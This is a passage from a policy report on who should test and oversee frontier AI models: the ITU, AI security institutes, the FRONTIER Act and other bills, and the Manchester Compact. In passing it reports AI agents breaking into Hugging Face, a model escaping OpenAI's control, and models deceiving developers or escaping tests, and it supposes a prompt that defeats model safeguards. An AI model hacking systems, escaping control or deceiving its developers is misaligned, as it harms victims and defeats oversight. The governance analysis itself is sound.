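Duplicating existing work damaged both ITU-IMPACT and New IP. For AI incidents, the risk of duplication depends on the type of incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face needed the same help as any hacking victim. Existing response teams know how to provide that help, so a new ITU centre would add little in such cases. But those teams have no established way to share reports that a model deceived its developer or escaped from a test, so a common channel for those reports would be new. New AI test standards are more likely to repeat existing work, as the EU and others have already complained.

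Any attempt to give the ITU authority over frontier models would likely split countries into blocs, though the split would probably look different from the one in 2012, when each side had dozens of countries. In the UN vote on the AI panel, only Paraguay sided with the United States. A vote that lopsided shows wider agreement than 77 to 33 did in 2012, but it could be worse for evaluation. Operators kept connecting calls after Dubai without agreeing on a treaty, but an evaluator cannot test an American model if its developer and the US government refuse to hand it over.

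Some governments and companies also choose a forum because they expect to win its votes. If this holds for AI, those who lose among engineers, or in the countries that host the developers, would take their proposals to a body where they can win. The evidence for this is weaker. China's state-backed institute is developing a testing system from an ITU standard, but the standard did not help anyone avoid a stricter one, because no stricter one existed. China also put its effort into founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which suggests that it does not consider the ITU's votes enough. The clearest attempt to use the ITU's procedures in Doha came from the United States, which tried to stop the ITU's work on AI governance altogether.

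### Where AI differs from the internet

Critics of the ITU could always point to the IETF as a working alternative. It was open to anyone and had written the internet's protocols, which were in use on every continent. Frontier AI has no equivalent. A few companies train the models in private, decide how to test them and choose how much to publish. Open-weight developers let others download their models, but that gives outsiders no say in how developers test the next ones. An ITU standard for AI tests would therefore not displace an open community that already does this work, so the strongest objection to New IP is much weaker against such a standard.

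An open community has formed around one part of AI, the connections between systems. Anthropic released a protocol for linking models to outside tools in November 2024, competitors adopted it, and a year later it moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Internet standards developed the same way, with working code first and a neutral organization to maintain it afterwards. Developers cooperated because they gain when their products can use the same tools. They gain much less from agreeing on a safety test that might delay a release. Safety therefore still lacks such a community, and the same weak incentive would make an ITU standard hard to get adopted.

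Relations inside the ITU may also have improved. Alexander argues that democracies' open battles with Russia and China over the internet are fading, and credits the US decision to give up its oversight of ICANN, which took effect in 2016. ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector. Alexander managed the end of US oversight for the US government, so she is well informed but hardly neutral. She was also writing a week before the Doha conference ended.

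Russia won none of the ITU's senior posts in Doha. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reports that diplomats had seen its campaign partly as an effort to gain more control over digital technology. The disagreement did not end with the election. Members still sent proposals to Doha on internet addresses, domain name security and who should pay for traffic, and the RCC still wants its treaty conference. The calm may also be partly due to the ITU having so little authority over the internet today. Governments seldom fight hard over a body that has little power over them, and a mandate to examine unreleased AI models would give them a reason to start again.

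## New institutions, and ways to divide the work

Governments that want independent tests of frontier models have mostly set up new institutions instead of asking the ITU or ISO. AI security institutes already do some of this testing, and the main proposals from late 2026 rely on these institutes, private evaluators or new government offices.

### The AI security institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and have since dropped "safety" from their names. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. Its budget was dozens of times the 1 million Swiss francs that the ITU Council approved for AI work in 2026.

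The US body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. It works with weapons and hacking specialists from other agencies.

Neither institute has its own statute. The British institute is part of a government department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

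Both institutes have relied on agreements with developers to get access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test major new models before and after release. That December, the two institutes published the results of their tests of OpenAI's o1 model. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The institutes could not have delayed the release even if the score had alarmed them.

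The US government has since taken a firmer line. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. It also reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But without a statute, a developer that refused could challenge the government's authority.

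Britain will not fill the same gap soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law.

### The institutes' network

In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed an international network of these institutes. The network has organised several joint tests.

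| Date | What members tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and language skills in Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| Early 2025 | Safeguards of two models in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Agents' hacking ability, and whether they leaked data or helped with fraud |

In the language test, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. People had to check the scores because the AI models that graded the answers made mistakes. Much of what members learned was about method, including how much small differences in set-up could change a result.

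The early tests used models that anyone could download, so members did not need a developer's permission. The tests therefore give little evidence that ten governments could share access to a secret model.

The network includes only one African country and excludes China, which hosts several leading developers. It cannot order anyone to do anything, although one member, the EU's AI Office, has legal powers. Its work depends on national budgets and on each new government's interest in AI safety.

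Expertise has limits too. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK institute's leaders told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. An ITU laboratory would have the same problem with fewer specialists.

### What scholars have proposed

Peter Cihon made an early case for existing standards bodies in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Cihon argued that international standards could spread good safety practices and build trust between rival developers and states, and urged AI researchers to join the work of ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. Laboratories could also write their own standards and bring them to these bodies later.

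Cihon's argument was partly about trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so an ISO standard for AI could influence national law without a new treaty. But these rules cover goods, and a chatbot used over the internet may count as a service. Governments can also depart from a standard that would not achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security, so the trade argument is weakest for tests of AI's hacking and weapons capabilities.

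Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether one central body should govern AI. They thought one could have more political weight, avoid duplication and make it easier for poorer countries to take part. But it could be slow, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. They concluded that a well-designed central body would be better than a fragmented system, but a badly designed one could be worse. In the meantime, they wanted researchers to monitor whether existing organisations coordinated or came into conflict. Under this approach, the ITU and ISO would continue their current work, but neither would automatically become the central body.

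In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify states, while each state regulated its own companies. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise airlines rather than inspecting every airline itself. Under the proposal, certified states could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states or to import products that relied on those states' AI.

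This would leave room for ISO and IEC to write technical standards that national laws could enforce. The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, which rates countries' laws, response teams and training, is a modest precedent for the certification, but a country with a poor rating doesn't lose access to any market. The United States would also have to accept foreign judgement of its AI oversight, which it is unlikely to do while it rejects global governance of AI.

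*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving an international agency more direct contact with developers. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. It could eventually send auditors into data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because a related agreement would deny advanced chips to those without a certified regulatory system.

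Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software is much harder to track than uranium. In response, the proposal calls for monitoring training rather than the finished model, because training needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. By the proposal's own account, the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many small sites.

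The agency would grow out of the institutes' network. If the institutes agreed on the best way to run a test and their governments put it into national rules, it would become a standard. Under the proposal, CEN, CENELEC and NIST would also supply test methods. ISO and IEC could do the same, but the new agency would do the monitoring that an expanded ITU might otherwise have done.

### The FRONTIER Act

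The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create an office in the US Commerce Department to oversee frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which reached two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those that also spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual outside audit.

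The bill defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. It includes any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the September escape while its training was still paused. But the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", so the company could have disputed this.

The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding.

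The FCC would have no part in this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would be the only way any federal body could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

Standards bodies could still contribute. Developers would have to explain how they use "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods, and the Commerce Department could set the format of reports. A form from SC 42 would be an obvious candidate, but the department could just as well write its own.

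Trahan revised the bill in November. The July version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revision would let states keep stronger ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

Two more bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who tests the models. The table includes them and the two other main proposals of late 2026.

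| Proposal | Who would check models or developers | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or bodies they license, plus evaluators inside companies | The government |
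| Manchester Compact | Independent experts | Not yet specified |

The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the largest role, including the power to make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, admit outside testers, and give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The law would also limit the use of AI to build its successors and let the government slow frontier development. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

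Embedded evaluators could see things that are hard to test from outside, such as internal messages about a failed test or whether AI agents were speeding up a company's research. A published standard could specify what they should record, but only the company or a law could give them access. They might also grow too friendly with the people they work beside, so someone other than the company should choose, pay and rotate them.

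Amodei's plan uses national institutions. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline would be faster than an ITU procedure, but it would not include other countries.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the testing and the embedded evaluators but thinks the plan relies too little on international agreement. Lifland believes that making advanced AI safe could require many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far too short to allow this without a deal. If that is right, good domestic inspectors will not be enough. A deal would need a way to check compliance in both countries, and neither the ITU nor ISO has one.

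### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check the developers' work, and AI benefits the public.

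The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries with most of the leading developers. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its commitments are political, not legally binding. Most developing countries also have no seat of their own, although the African Union is a member.

The UK AI Security Institute has the main technical role. It will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain has offered its expertise to other countries. The government has announced another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services, but has not said how much the institute will get.

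The institute could draft standards much faster than SC 42, which might later adopt the text through its quicker procedures. Countries outside the G20 would then get a vote, though only after the most important choices had been made.

### Dividing the work

The World Internet Conference recommends assigning responsibilities according to what each organisation controls, what information it can get and how well it can respond. On that basis, the work could be divided as follows.

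| Function | Best-placed body | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and report formats | SC 42 | The OECD supplies a draft, the ITU helps countries use it |
| Test methods | The institutes' network | SC 42 standardises what testers record |
| Running tests | National institutes | Licensed private evaluators |
| Accrediting testers | National accreditors, with a government office for frontier tests | ISO and IEC write the general requirements |
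| Receiving reports | A national office with legal powers | Cybersecurity teams, the institutes' network and the ITU pass on warnings |
| Compelling action | National governments and the EU | None |

SC 42 is a good place to set vocabulary and report formats because many countries will use them and they need not change with every model. A government can then require its suppliers to use the format without waiting for a treaty. Wasi and colleagues point out that US agencies did this with the "software bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. They also warn that large companies can shape a standard so that smaller ones struggle to afford to comply, so the format should be short and free to use.

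Test methods should come from the people who run the tests. When a method stops working on a new model, the institutes can change it within days and tell each other why. The objection is that a few rich countries would then decide what counts as dangerous. The network could partly address this by inviting other countries to repeat tests on public models, perhaps in rounds that the ITU organises, as it did for 5G, but it could not safely share everything about tests for biological weapons.

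National institutes should run the most sensitive tests and leave much of the rest to private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for US legislation, warns that the severe-risk evaluations and audits the blueprint would require depend on methods that do not yet exist. A law could therefore require tests before anyone can do them well, so governments would need to fund research on methods at the same time.

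Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the market for these evaluations develops. Public money would be safer than payments from the developers being tested.

Few accreditors could judge a test of hidden abilities, so a government office with help from an AI security institute should decide who is competent to run one. Under a useful rule in the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to explain how it will keep its methods current, and would lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. An ISO standard has no comparable penalty for being out of date.

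Incident reports should go to a national office that can demand records from the developer. That office would investigate the model and warn other developers. Existing cybersecurity teams would help the victims of any attack. The institutes' network could carry urgent technical warnings between members, and the ITU could keep a list of contacts for the many countries outside the network.

Only governments and the EU can fine a developer or stop it from using a model. Splitting this power between an international committee and a national regulator would give the developer another decision to dispute while the model kept running.

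### Whether divided duties leave gaps

Each organisation can do its own job properly and still miss a danger that becomes clear only when someone combines their information. Something like this happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The US officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had made an automatic control system much more powerful. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

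However, those officials worked for the same agency as the ones who certified the aircraft. Putting every function in one institution would not necessarily have helped, because the information still had to reach the right people. The same would be true of a large international AI agency.

A better safeguard is to require each organisation to pass on what it finds by a deadline. The FRONTIER Act does this in the United States by giving verifiers 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also help if each country named one office that must act when nobody is sure who is responsible for a problem.

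The gaps between countries are harder to close. Suppose a British evaluator finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards on two American models and one Chinese model, and a hospital in Ghana uses one of these models. The UK institute can tell the American companies and CAISI the same day. It has no comparable arrangement with the Chinese developer, and Ghana is outside the network.

An ITU contact list could help with both, but sending the full prompt to 194 governments would give some of them a new means of attack. The institute could send the details only to the three developers and use the list to tell everyone else which features to switch off until a fix is ready. Ghana would have to trust a warning it could not check, and the Chinese developer would have to decide whether a message from a British government laboratory was genuine.
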